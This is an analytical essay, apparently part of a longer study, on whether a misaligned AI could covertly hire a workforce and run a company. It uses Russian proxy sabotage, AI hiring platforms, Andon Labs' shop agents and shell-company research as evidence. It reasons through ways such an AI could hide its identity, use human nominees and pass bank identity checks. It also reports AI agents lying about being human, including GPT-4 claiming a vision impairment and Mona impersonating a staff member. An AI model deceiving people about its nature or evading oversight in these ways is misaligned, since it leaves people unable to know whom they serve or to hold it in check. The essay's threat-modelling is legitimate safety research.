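Russia used to do more of this work itself. The risk firm Dragonfly found that Russian officers carried out 64% of the incidents it recorded in Europe before 2022, and fewer than one in ten since 2024 (Cole, 2026, *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high*). After the invasion of Ukraine, European governments expelled about half of the Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover, and Moscow turned to local criminals and people it could recruit online.

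Counts of the incidents depend on how much proof the counter requires. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Russia is ramping up its attempts to kill opponents in Europe* (2026), gives 191 acts of sabotage, arson and other disruption that Western officials have linked to Russia. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a Dutch research institute, and the think tank GLOBSEC include only cases they can confidently attribute to Russia, and had found 151 by February 2026, according to ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026). The attacks seem to be getting more serious. The International Institute for Strategic Studies found that arson attacks rose from seven to 14 in the year to September 2026, and incidents involving explosives from four to 11, according to The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026).

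ICCT has identified 172 people who took part, about 95% of them ordinary citizens with no formal link to Russian intelligence. Eleven were under 18, the youngest was 16, and another 14 were between 18 and 21. The largest group came from former Soviet countries. Most of them were in their thirties, forties or fifties, and many were refugees in debt or out of work. Forty-four of the 172 had criminal records.

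Nearly all of them did it for money, usually not much. About half travelled to the target country for the job, and most of those received a few hundred euros. *Les opérations « hybrides » russes en Europe* (Gloaguen, 2026) describes a group whose members had reportedly earned about €400 each when French police arrested them before they could leave for Berlin by bus. Convinced supporters of the Kremlin often received several thousand euros, probably because they were willing to attempt more ambitious attacks.

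### How many knew whom they were working for?

There seems to be no full count of how many recruits knew who they were working for. ICCT found clear pro-Kremlin views in 26 of the 172, and 25 of those 26 knew they were acting for Russian intelligence, so the minimum is 25, or about 15%. ICCT says the youngest recruits often did not know, but it gives no number and doesn't say how many of the other 146 knew. Poland's Internal Security Agency also reports that some recruits had no idea they were working for Moscow, according to the news aggregator Newswav.

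Some suspects may be feigning this ignorance, since they have good reason to deny working for a foreign intelligence service. But a researcher in Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe* says that recruiters do not always identify themselves as Russian intelligence, and that in Ukraine they lure some people into actions that seem unrelated to it. The handlers can then use those actions to pressure the recruit.

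Recruiters also lie about the purpose of a task. ICCT describes Russian-backed channels that posed as British right-wing extremists and offered money for attacks on mosques and police vehicles. In another case, a recruit failed to burn down a house. Handlers then offered a reward for the attack in a white supremacist group and falsely claimed that people of colour lived there. Anyone who accepted would have had his own motive and no reason to ask for another explanation.

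These recruits were less unwitting than the workers in the reference case. Someone who sets fire to a building knows what he is doing and that it is a crime, even if he does not know who wants it done. The couriers are a closer match because, according to the IISS, some may not know what is in their packages. The robot company would have to deceive its workers about the job itself, which they would see every day.

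### The fires in Estonia

In January 2025 somebody set fire to a Coop grocery shop in Osula, a village in Estonia, and later to Slava Ukraina ("Glory to Ukraine"), a restaurant in Tallinn. The Latvian news site Jauns.lv reports in *Kas ir cilvēki, kuri izpilda Maskavas pasūtījumus?* that investigators traced both fires to Ivan Chihaial, a Moldovan citizen born in 1992, who was working for the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

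The shop fire was a test. After Chihaial set it, the GRU assigned him to burn the restaurant, and he brought in a cousin, also a Moldovan citizen named Ivan Chihaial. The two men left Estonia after the second fire, and police later detained them in Italy.

In July 2025 an Estonian court sentenced the first Chihaial to six and a half years in prison. It sentenced his cousin to two and a half years, of which he had to serve six months. Investigators had found that the cousin did not know about the connection to Russian intelligence. He was still guilty because he knew he was burning down a restaurant. The restaurant's name might also have made him wonder about the motive.

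The GRU did not have to deceive the cousin, because Chihaial recruited him. A relative's request probably needs less explanation than a stranger's. ICCT also found that friends were crucial in recruiting young people, and that roughly 90% of the people in its dataset acted with at least one other person. Many recruits therefore had somebody to talk to, usually someone as guilty as they were, rather than following instructions on a phone alone.

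### Who gets caught

European police have arrested many of these people. Poland opened 69 espionage investigations in 2024 and 2025, as many as in the previous three decades, and arrested 62 people. In 2024, parcels sent from Lithuania caught fire in DHL warehouses in Germany, Poland and Britain, and prosecutors later charged at least 20 people, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Linked to 151 Hybrid Warfare Operations in Europe Since 2022* (2026). Lithuanian prosecutors charged 13 people from at least seven countries over two plots to kill activists.

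These datasets don't show what share of recruits are caught, because they mostly contain people whom investigators have already identified. ICCT's figures suggest that many are missing. It lists 172 people and 151 incidents, and 90% of the people had a partner. If no one else was involved and each person took part in only one incident, they could account for at most about 95 incidents. The rest must involve people who did several jobs or people nobody has found, and both are likely. In *Mapping Russia's covert low-level agent networks in Europe*, Schuurman (2026) studied 145 agents and found that more than a third had taken part in several operations. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 and rarely identified who was responsible.

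Such incidents can also take a long time to recognize. Of the 41 incidents that ICCT added in its latest update, 20 dated from 2024 and one from 2023. By the time an arson is recognized, whoever hired the arsonist already has the result they wanted, but discovery after a year or two could still come in time to stop a robot factory that needed several years.

The organisers are much harder to arrest. UNITED24 Media's *By Day, He Taught Salsa in Russia* describes a Cuban-born dance teacher living in Russia who recruited at least a dozen people for sabotage in four EU countries in 2024. After an explosion on a Polish railway line in November 2025, the two main suspects escaped to Belarus, and Poland charged a man accused of helping them (Notes from Poland, 2026). The IISS concludes that arrests can disrupt the networks but are unlikely to deter the intelligence services behind them, according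 to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian sabotage attacks across Europe fall short of strategic goals, threats remain*.

However, organisers who are out of reach can still be identified. Schuurman found that Russian officers worked through handlers and intermediaries in compartmentalised networks, but sometimes carelessly exposed their direct links to recruits. The Estonian and Lithuanian investigations both led to Russian military intelligence. Russia can tolerate being identified because other governments can do little to its officers on its own territory. A misaligned AI whose developer could still shut it down would need to keep its identity secret, so a similar mistake could end the whole project.

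### A prank, a shelf of laptops and a bank account

In 2017 two women smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport. They said they thought they were taking part in a prank for a television show. If so, they were deceived far more than the Estonian cousin, since they did not know they were harming anyone. They only had to believe the story until the act was over, and it explained why a stranger would pay for something odd and why the victim must not be told. Malaysian police arrested both women, but several of the North Korean suspects had already left the country.

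Christina Chapman's work lasted much longer. She kept company laptops in her Arizona home and let North Korean IT workers use them from abroad, so that their American employers believed the workers were in the United States. She pleaded guilty and went to prison. Someone in her position almost certainly realizes that an employer is being deceived, but may find it hard to tell who is using the laptops. A laptop host is therefore more like a semi-witting worker than an unwitting one. The employers were unwitting, because they did not know the real identity or loyalties of the staff they were paying.

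Money mules are people who pass criminals' money through their own bank accounts, often for a small commission. Some believe they have taken a legitimate job processing payments, and others suspect the truth but want the money. Police cannot easily tell the two groups apart, because a mule who admits to knowing the truth is confessing to a crime. The mule mainly supplies a name that satisfies the bank's identity checks, which takes no skill and very little explanation.

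In all three schemes, as in the sabotage campaign, the organiser pays for something that almost anyone in the right place can provide, such as physical work, an address or a name. If one person drops out or is arrested, the organiser can replace them.

### From an errand to a job

A robot factory could not treat its workers this way. Somebody who assembles motors has to learn the work and do it to the same standard every day. New workers make mistakes, so constantly replacing staff would be expensive. Factory workers would also share a building for months, which would give them time to compare what they had noticed. The sabotage recruits had a partner or a small group at most, and many left the country as soon as they had finished.

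Failure also matters more in a factory than in a sabotage campaign. Kinga Redlowska, co-author of a report on Russia's campaign, points out in RUSI's *Russia's 'disposable' saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026) that even failed attacks help Russia by creating fear and using up security resources. Russia can therefore use unreliable people for sabotage, but it has had less success with them where the result mattered. Most of the killing plots that Western officials have made public since 2022 failed, and one intelligence official told the Associated Press that this may be because proxies are worse at such work than Russia's own officers. The evidence is incomplete, since successful killings may not have been traced to Russia, but a factory whose staff performed like these recruits would produce very few working robots.

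One objection is that the recruits are less disposable than they look. A commentary in The Moscow Times (2026) argues that Soviet intelligence services hired untrained agents hoping to develop them, and gave those who did well harder assignments and secret training. ICCT sees a similar pattern today, in which recruits start with small tasks for small sums and move on to major arson or explosives attacks for more money. An AI could perhaps build a permanent workforce the same way, starting people on errands and keeping those who proved reliable.

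But the people who do the harder work tend to know more. The Kremlin supporters in ICCT's dataset carried out the more sophisticated attacks, and nearly all of them knew whom they were serving. Poland's security agency says Russia is now moving away from cheap one-time recruits towards organised crime networks and more professional operations. If an AI made the same change, it would gain skilled people but lose much of the reason for hiring strangers, which was that they didn't know whom they were working for.

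The reference case also involves far more people than the known Russian sabotage. With staff turnover like that at Oak Ridge, the company would employ nearly 13,000 people over two years, about 75 times as many as ICCT has identified in four years of Russian sabotage. Even if most recruits remain undiscovered, nobody has shown that covert recruitment can work on this scale.

None of this rules out the reference case, because the robot company's jobs would be legal. It could advertise them openly, interview applicants and train the people it hired. Its workers would be freer to talk than an arsonist because they would have no crime to hide, but there would also be no fire for the police to investigate. The successes and failures of Russia's recruiters are therefore equally weak evidence about whether an AI could staff a factory in secret.

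Strangers hired online seem better suited to peripheral jobs at such a company. An AI without a body might need someone to receive a delivery, look at a building, sign a lease or appear in person as the owner. A person can do these short tasks without knowing much, and marketplaces where AI agents post jobs for people already exist. The owner on paper poses a risk to the AI, however, because the same name has to stay on the documents. That person would be harder to replace than a courier and would have years to wonder who was really giving the orders.

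## What has happened when an AI did the hiring?

The best-known case of an AI hiring a person comes from a 2023 test in which ARC Evals, the organisation that later became METR, examined whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could act on its own in the world. A short excerpt in which the model lied to a worker became famous, but the longer transcript in ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* shows how much help the model had.

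### The worker who asked about robots

The researchers told GPT-4 to hire someone to open an account with 2Captcha. This service solves CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from software. They gave the model a false name, a debit card with $250, and an account on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs. The model had no browser, so a researcher carried out its typed commands and described the resulting pages in text.

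GPT-4 wrote the advertisement, offered $20 and chose a worker, who opened the account within minutes. Logging in required another CAPTCHA, and the model planned to pass it to a second copy of itself. The researcher replaced this plan with a hint that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 then asked the worker, who solved one and jokingly asked whether the customer was a robot. The model reasoned that it should hide that it was one and make up an excuse, and replied that it had a vision impairment. The worker solved a second puzzle, but it expired before GPT-4 could enter the answer, and the researcher ended the test.

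The model made up the lie itself, although the researchers had already given it a false name to use. The test is now too old to show what AI can do. The worker's behaviour is still of some interest, because a single clue was enough for the worker to guess the fourth secret, that the customer was an AI. The worker then accepted a one-line excuse, perhaps because the job was small and there was little reason to argue with a paying customer.

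### A marketplace for AI customers

The software engineer Alexander Liteplo launched RentAHuman in February 2026 so that AI agents could hire people without a researcher acting for them. People create profiles listing their skills, location and rates. An agent connects through an API, which lets programs send each other requests, or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking AI models to outside tools. The agent can search the profiles or post a request stating the task, the price and the proof of completion required. People apply, and the agent or its owner picks one. RentAHuman says it holds the money in escrow until the customer has checked the proof and approved the work.

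One of the first requests offered $100 to anyone who would stand in a crowded place with a sign saying that an AI had paid for it. Another asked someone to collect a registered parcel from a post office. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* described the site as probably a gimmick, and reported Liteplo's claim of 10,000 users in 48 hours. According to The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks*, the site soon claimed more than 81,000 registered people and around 80 active agents, or about a thousand people per agent. By December its home page claimed more than 787,000 profiles.

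### Sign-ups and finished jobs

A profile shows only that somebody signed up. RentAHuman's home page doesn't say how many jobs have been completed, but two independent studies give a rough idea of how much hiring took place.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded the 303 requests publicly visible on 20 February. The site's home page advertised 12,049 "total bounties", the site's name for paid tasks. The 303 requests were for exactly 12,049 workers in total, so the site probably counted a single request for 500 people to follow a social media account as 500 bounties.

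The site listed 37 of the requests as completed, but for 35 of these it recorded no worker as hired. One table in the paper puts the share of places filled at 0.8%, but a total elsewhere in the paper implies about 2.4%. People were willing to work, since the median request had 29 applications. One of the researchers applied for a task that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof, but the customer neither accepted the application nor paid.

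In May, YeckehZaare (2026) collected 779 paid tasks for *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*. All but one came from RentAHuman, and two rival marketplaces had one listing between them. Customers had cancelled 404 of the 779 tasks. In October, the El País journalist Pérez Colomé (2026) still described RentAHuman's success as symbolic in *Hire a human*.

### Which requests came from an AI?

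Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of the 303 requests, about a third, came through the API or MCP. This figure could overstate or understate the share posted by agents, because people can also use those channels and agents can post through an ordinary browser. Some of the accounts were almost certainly automated. One posted 20 requests, typically 28 seconds apart.

The site's own labels are also unreliable. In February it labelled 300 of the 303 customers as human, including every customer that had used the API or MCP. In May it labelled 72 of YeckehZaare's 779 listings, about 9%, as posted by an agent or bot, and those 72 came from only 20 displayed names. Liteplo told Pérez Colomé that people who run or use agents post most of the listings. In October Peter Weiler, a Hungarian artist, hired someone himself through the site, paying them $70 to stand in a Budapest square with a sign that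 falsely read "An AI hired me for this job".

A worker on RentAHuman therefore can't reliably tell whether the customer is a person. This would help an AI pass as human, and the many human customers would make it harder to spot.

Some workers did not know what their tasks were for either. An automated system called GroundAssist posted seven requests for people to phone a public library and send the answers to an address where software collected them. In Porto, someone earned €9 for walking slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and filming it, although the listing gave no reason. An account that connected through MCP did state its purpose when it offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, explaining "I need a body". The 31 people who applied may have taken this as a joke.

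Marketplaces could screen out the crudest abuse. Seven simple rules, most of them based on suspicious words, flagged 52 of Mehta and Deshkumar's 303 requests, and the researchers judged 51 of those to be abusive. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a filter would also have to recognise harmless-looking steps that combine into something dangerous. The robot company's jobs would usually be of this kind, each harmless on its own.

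An employer without a body is at a disadvantage because it can't inspect the work in person. YeckehZaare found requests for photographs as proof in 37% of the listings studied, for evidence of the worker's identity in 31%, and for repeated checks in 19%. Requests for physical action, proof of location or repeated checks were more common in listings labelled agent or bot (75%) than in those labelled human (55%). YeckehZaare treats this difference as a hypothesis because the agent listings came from so few names. If the difference is real, an AI that managed people remotely would leave more evidence of its instructions than a foreman who gave orders aloud.

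### An AI that ran a shop

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI systems in real businesses, has given AI agents regular staff. In 2026 its founders signed a three-year lease on a shop in the city. They gave $100,000 and a corporate card to Luna, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and told it to make a profit. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Luna found contractors on Yelp and recruited staff through LinkedIn, Indeed and Craigslist. According to RetailWire, it interviewed applicants for five to 15 minutes, did most of the talking, and offered jobs to about half of them. It had two full-time employees at first and later three.

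Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI. RetailWire says Luna told them only if they asked. Luna told Andon Labs that saying so upfront "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants".

In May the company opened a café in Stockholm under a second agent, Mona, which hired two baristas. Fortune (2026) reports that Mona posted the advertisements, screened the applications, interviewed people by phone and made the offers on its own. When Mona applied for an alcohol licence, it impersonated an Andon Labs employee because it believed officials would give priority to a human. An earlier agent, which ran a vending machine at Anthropic's offices, had claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

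Luna and Mona had everyday reasons to conceal that they were AIs. Each was trying to fill a post or get a licence, and being taken for a human seemed to help. An AI with a secret plan would have the same reasons, so an investigator who caught it posing as a human would learn little about its aims.

### What the agents got wrong

The two agents were poor managers in ways that would matter to a secret employer. According to Moneywise, Luna failed to schedule any staff for the shop's second day and tried to hire a painter from Afghanistan. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which relays a New York Times report, says that Luna approved every request for time off, even when this meant closing the shop. Luna also posted one employee's salary in a public channel on the staff's Slack. After four months the business was down $62,000.

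Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' own account, in which the baristas put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and called it the "Hall of Shame". At the robot company, a similar shelf might show visitors the purchases the AI wanted to hide.

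These mistakes may not last. Andon Labs plans to try new models in the shop as companies release them, and a better one might remember the rota and keep salaries private.

### What the humans did

Andon Labs is the legal employer of Luna's staff. It guarantees their pay, and its researchers review the agent's messages to them. In *On Running a Real Business*, Luna describes ordering tinned seafood and changing work schedules without human approval, and turning to "the Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear. An agent's account of its own independence is weak evidence, especially when, according to Moneywise, that agent "routinely overpromised" and even lied.

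The first employee the shop dismissed had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. As Stan (2026) explains in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training, but took no further action. Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the decision and carried it out.

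Headlines that an AI had fired someone were therefore only partly true. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for the shop except as marketing for Andon Labs. That may be unfair to the research, but Andon Labs sells its knowledge of AI agents, so it gains from stories that make the agents seem independent.

### How the staff responded

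Kaia Rivera, who opens the shop each morning, called Luna the most lenient boss she had ever had. She also said "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation", because Luna forgets things. She thought an AI boss would not work without humans around it. The baristas likewise corrected Mona instead of trying to cook the eggs.

This is weak evidence about whether employees would obey an AI that asked for something troubling, because only a handful of people were involved and their pay did not depend on pleasing the agent. But it suggests that a forgetful manager needs well-informed staff. The calutron operators at Oak Ridge could work without knowing the purpose of their work because engineers had designed the process and were there to fix it. Rivera could make up for Luna's lapses because she knew what a shop was for. A misaligned AI that wanted to keep its workers ignorant would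 have to manage much better than Luna did. Otherwise, it would need workers who understood enough to correct its mistakes, and they might also notice things that did not make sense.

### Would a duty to disclose help?

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems so that people who interact with them directly know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. California's law on undisclosed bots is narrower. It covers attempts to mislead people in order to make a sale or influence a vote, so it may not cover a job interview. Mehta and Deshkumar want marketplaces to be required to tell workers whether a customer is an AI agent.

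Such rules would help workers who deal with honest companies and give a regulator a reason to act against a company that broke them. They would do less to expose the hidden employer in the reference case, because the robot company could comply with them. Luna's staff know that their manager is an AI and still come to work. The robot company would only have to hide that no human had chosen the AI's goals.

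### From three employees to 5,000

| Case | People hired | What they knew about the AI | What humans supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test, 2023 | One | The worker guessed, and the model denied it | The account, false name, card and browsing, and one hint |
| RentAHuman, 2026 | Unknown, apparently few | Nothing they could check | Most of the requests |
| Andon Labs' shop and café, 2026 | Two or three at a time in each | Not always disclosed at the shop's interviews, known to staff later | The money and supervision, and at the shop the lease and legal employment |

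AI agents can evidently find people, interview them and get small jobs done, and workers will sometimes accept a task without learning who wants it or why. The largest staff in these cases was three people, while the reference case needs more than 1,500 times as many. That gap could close faster than its size suggests, because an agent that can hold one interview can hold thousands at once. Coordinating thousands of people in a factory is harder. The agent with three employees lost track of its own attendance policy, so it is not close to being able to do this.

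There is even less evidence about secrecy. No agent here is known to have hidden what it was, or what the work was for, from a regular workforce for months. GPT-4's lie only had to be believed for a few minutes, and Andon Labs publicised its experiments. An agent that hid itself well on RentAHuman would be missing from this record, but it would have been hiring people for errands.

Luna and Mona also never had to enter legal agreements on their own. Andon Labs provided the shop's lease and the employees' contracts, and it knew it was acting for an AI. The robot company would need a person or a company to do the same, and anyone involved who knew as much as Andon Labs does could reveal the secret.

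## Can a company be registered and banked with no identifiable person behind it?

Andon Labs had to act for Luna because software is not a legal person and can't rent a shop or employ anyone in its own name. An AI that wanted to employ 5,000 people would need a company, a tax number, a bank account and a way to pay wages. Setting up each of these normally requires giving the name of a human being.

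The beneficial owner of a company is the human who ultimately owns or controls it, who may differ from the shareholder on paper. Know-your-customer rules legally require banks and similar firms to identify their customers and the people behind them. Both are based on the assumption that a human ultimately controls the company. If an AI directed a company through an owner who followed its advice, the owner could truthfully give his own name on every form.

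### From registration to the first wage

| Point | Person normally identified | What can stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Company registry | A director, manager or owner, depending on the country | Whether that person makes the decisions |
| Tax number | Someone who answers for the company's taxes | The same, as long as the company pays |
| Bank account | The beneficial owner and whoever operates the account | Who advises or instructs the owner |
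| Payroll provider, if the company uses one | Someone with authority to order payments | Who owns the company, if the provider relies on the bank's check |

The bank is the most important check. A company can run its own payroll, but it can't easily pay 5,000 people without an account. The bank also keeps seeing the company's payments after the account opens, whereas a registry may hear from the company only once a year. Wage and safety filings begin after the first payday, but they mostly concern the workers.

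### The law in late 2026

The United States started to build a national database of beneficial owners, then abandoned most of it. The Corporate Transparency Act required most companies to report their owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted American companies and American owners. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, calculates in *Corporate Transparency* (2026) that this removed the reporting requirement for more than 99% of the entities it had covered.

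In August 2026 FinCEN made the exemption permanent and said it would delete the ownership information Americans had already reported, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). Foreign companies that register to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners. If the robot company in the reference case were American, it would not have to report its owner to FinCEN.

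Most states ask companies for reports that may name officers or managers, but GAO notes that these people may not be the beneficial owners. It asked the Treasury to look for ways to fill this gap, and the Treasury disagreed. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, has also asked the United States to make ownership information available (Bloomberg Law, *OECD Asks US for Progress on Beneficial Ownership Information*, 2026). The law firm Butler Snow doubts that the exemption settles the matter (*FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act*, 2026).

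For now, the exemption leaves banks with more of the work of identifying who owns a company. Their trade association has replied that banks cannot do this alone for risky companies, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). Transparency International U.S. (2026) and several other groups have asked Congress to extend the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American law against money laundering, to firms that form companies for customers.

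Britain, by contrast, has tightened its identity checks. Its register, Companies House, used to accept information without verifying it. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) mentions an entry for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". Since 18 November 2025, new directors have had to prove their identity before acting. Existing directors and people with significant control, the British term for beneficial owners, had a year from that date to do so.

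By 11 November 2026 Companies House had verified 12.18 million appointments, about 83% of those on the register, according to ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026). These are roles, not people, since one person can hold several, according to Biometric Update's *UK Companies House reaches 90% digital ID compliance after first year* (2026). Companies House also says better detection stopped more than 2,700 suspicious attempts to form a company.

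The scheme still has gaps. It was to extend later to companies that act as directors and to the officers of companies that own other companies (Mondaq, *New Requirements To Verify Your Identity With Companies House*, 2025). The government has put off checks on people who file documents for companies until at least November 2027 (Mondaq, *UK Government Publishes Updated ECCTA Transition Plan*, 2026).

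Penalties have been small so far. In September 2026 a London court convicted three directors in the first prosecutions over identity verification and fined them between £80 and £307. Mondaq's *UK Companies House Warns Directors To Verify Identities After First Prosecutions* (2026) reports that two had signed company accounts while unverified, and that the third had let one of them continue as a director. Gateley Legal's *Directors Prosecuted For Failing To Verify Their Identity* (2026) adds that an unverified director's acts for the company generally remain valid. Both unverified directors eventually proved who they were, so they seem to have been careless rather than hiding their identities.

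The European Union's new anti-money-laundering regulation is due to apply from 2027. Because it is a regulation, it will bind banks and other firms in every member state directly.

The British check makes it much harder to put an invented person on the register. But the robot company's owner on paper would be a real person, and the check does not establish that the person registered is the one making the decisions.

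### Asking for a company without giving a name

In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether corporate service providers, the firms that form and sell companies, carry out their legal duties. They posed as 21 invented consultants who wanted a company to limit their liability, lower their taxes and keep their affairs confidential. They sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 providers in 182 countries.

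International standards require that authorities be able to trace a company to its real owner. The researchers counted a reply as fully compliant if it asked for a certified copy of a government photo ID. The providers did not ask for proper identification in 48% of their replies, and in 22% they did not ask for any.

All the customers were fictitious, and no provider met one. A present-day AI could write the same emails, so the experiment tests fairly directly whether a customer without a body or a passport would get past the first contact.

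Anonymous companies were easier to get in rich countries than in tax havens, contrary to what most people expected. Findley and colleagues calculated that a customer would have to approach, on average, about 25 providers in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and 8 in rich ones before one offered a company without requiring any identification. In eight places, including Jersey, the Cayman Islands and Denmark, no provider made such an offer.

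About 42% of the American providers that replied asked for no documents, compared with 16.5% in the international sample, and only 10 of 1,722 asked for notarised ones. EGAP's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* concludes that compliance is highest where governments regulate and audit these providers. Providers in poorer countries complied more often than those in rich ones, so expense is probably not the main obstacle to compliance.

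Many providers never answered, and in the American sample 77% of approaches got no reply. Silence could have been a way of turning down a suspicious customer, so the researchers wrote again to the silent firms under another name, asking only whether they were still in business. More than 90% ignored that email too, so the first silence was rarely a form of screening.

The researchers also varied how suspicious the customer looked. A link to a corrupt country barely changed how often providers offered an untraceable company. A link to terrorism reduced such offers in the international sample from 8.7% of approaches to 5.4%. A maker of warehouse robots would raise neither suspicion, so it would meet little resistance even from providers who took risk seriously.

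The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after a decade of new rules.

| Result, as a share of approaches | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Request for certified identification | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Request for weaker identification | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Offer with no identification | 8.7% | 10% |

Findley and colleagues warn that the two groups of providers differed and that the changes may be too small to mean much. It is safer to say that the new rules brought no visible improvement than that things got worse.

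These figures count offers to form a company, rather than companies actually formed. The researchers bought nothing in the first experiment, and a provider that didn't ask for a passport by email might have asked for one before finishing the paperwork. Both rounds took place before Britain began checking directors' identities, so they are poor evidence of whether someone could form a British company anonymously today.

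The researchers also recorded only what providers asked for, not whether they could recognise a false document, so the results don't show whether AI-made passports and driving licences would be accepted. In the second round, about 62% of the providers who wanted any identification would have accepted something less than a certified copy. Findley and colleagues describe such documents as easier to fake. If AI makes convincing forgeries cheap, these weaker checks will probably fail first, because certification at least puts another person between the forger and the provider.

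### What banks ask

The same researchers also asked 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediary firms to open accounts for 12 companies they had formed, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021). The companies were formed in places with different reputations, from New Zealand to the Seychelles.

Banks are supposed to look harder at riskier customers, but *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) reports that a company's risk made little or no difference to how often banks replied, offered an account or properly identified the owner. About a third of the replies that asked for documents did not specify that these had to identify the beneficial owner, according to ICIJ, so any representative's papers might have been enough.

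The banks were no more interested in a company with a turnover of $30 million than in one with $500,000. The researchers suggest that banks follow fixed routines instead of weighing each case. This would hinder a hidden AI employer, because a clerk who asks every customer for a passport will ask its company for one too, however respectable the company seems. It would also help, because the clerk may accept any genuine passport.

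The experiment can't show whether a bank would open an account for a company with nobody behind it. *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021) explains that the companies had a real owner, one of the researchers, and that the emails contained no false information. The companies were also small compared with the reference case. If the robot company paid its 5,000 workers $50,000 a year each, wages alone would come to $250 million, more than eight times the largest turnover in the experiment. A bank would probably want to know where that money came from and to meet someone from the company.

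### A company under the control of software

The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that software could run a company with no human in charge, first in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014). A limited liability company, or LLC, is an American form of company whose owners, called members, set its rules in an operating agreement.

*The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, 2016) argues that an enforceable agreement can give legal effect to the states of an algorithm. Although software is not a legal person, an LLC is one and can own property and sign contracts. The LLC is bound by its operating agreement, which could make the company's actions depend on what a program decides. If the human founder then left, the program would have most of the practical powers of a legal person without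 any legislature having granted them.

The founder's departure is the doubtful step. Critics argue that the law would not allow a company with no members, although at least one accepts a variant in which two companies own each other, so each has a member. Bayern (2019) asks whether a memberless company differs from one with thousands of members who can act only if all of them agree. He adds that American states generally let the law of the place where a company was formed govern its internal rules, so one permissive jurisdiction might be enough.

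Others have objected that judges would find a way to stop this, either because it is too far from anything the law has dealt with or because they would fear robots taking over the world. Bayern rejects these objections in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019). In Cambridge Blog's *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), he says that new statutes in Vermont and Wyoming would come close to protecting the technique, but concedes that everything in law is open to dispute.

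Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepts Bayern's claim that anyone can give an algorithm legal personhood by putting it in control of an LLC, but finds it much more alarming than Bayern does. LoPucki's main argument in *Algorithmic Entities* is that companies without human controllers "greatly exacerbate the threat of artificial intelligence".

Bayern and his critics mainly argue about whether such a company would be valid. But even a valid one would be conspicuous, which is a problem for a misaligned AI with a secret workforce. The company's operating agreement would state that software was in charge, so any bank, lawyer or large supplier that asked to see it would learn part of what the AI most needed to hide. The company would also have no beneficial owner to name when a bank asked for one.

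In a 2014 essay, Bayern avoids the need for a bank account by having the software hold Bitcoin. That might work for a program that sells online storage, but the robot company's workers, landlords and tax offices would expect ordinary money. So even if Bayern is right about the law, an AI that wanted to avoid notice would be better off with an ordinary company and a human owner.

### A person who signs

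Finding such a person is not difficult. A nominee holds a position in a company, such as director or shareholder, on behalf of somebody else. *Signatures for Sale* (Nielson and Sharman, 2022) reports that in the later experiments, 14% of the company providers willing to do business suggested some kind of nominee arrangement without being asked.

Most nominees are probably harmless. Large corporate groups use them to supervise subsidiaries, and a development bank may appoint one to watch over its investment. At the other extreme, some nominees only sell their signatures and know nothing about the business. Nielson and Sharman describe British shell companies with Cypriot nominees that were connected with the 2020 explosion in Beirut's harbour, which killed more than 200 people. The British government's guidance *Risks common to trust or company service providers* lists nominee arrangements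 among its reasons for rating these providers a high risk for money laundering.

A company's owner can stay hidden even after the authorities discover what the company is doing. In December 2009 the authorities in Bangkok searched a plane and found North Korean weapons on their way to Iran, a breach of international sanctions. Findley and colleagues report that a New Zealand shell company had leased the plane and that there was no information on who controlled the company. Hiding the owner did not save the cargo, though, and a robot factory would be much harder to replace.

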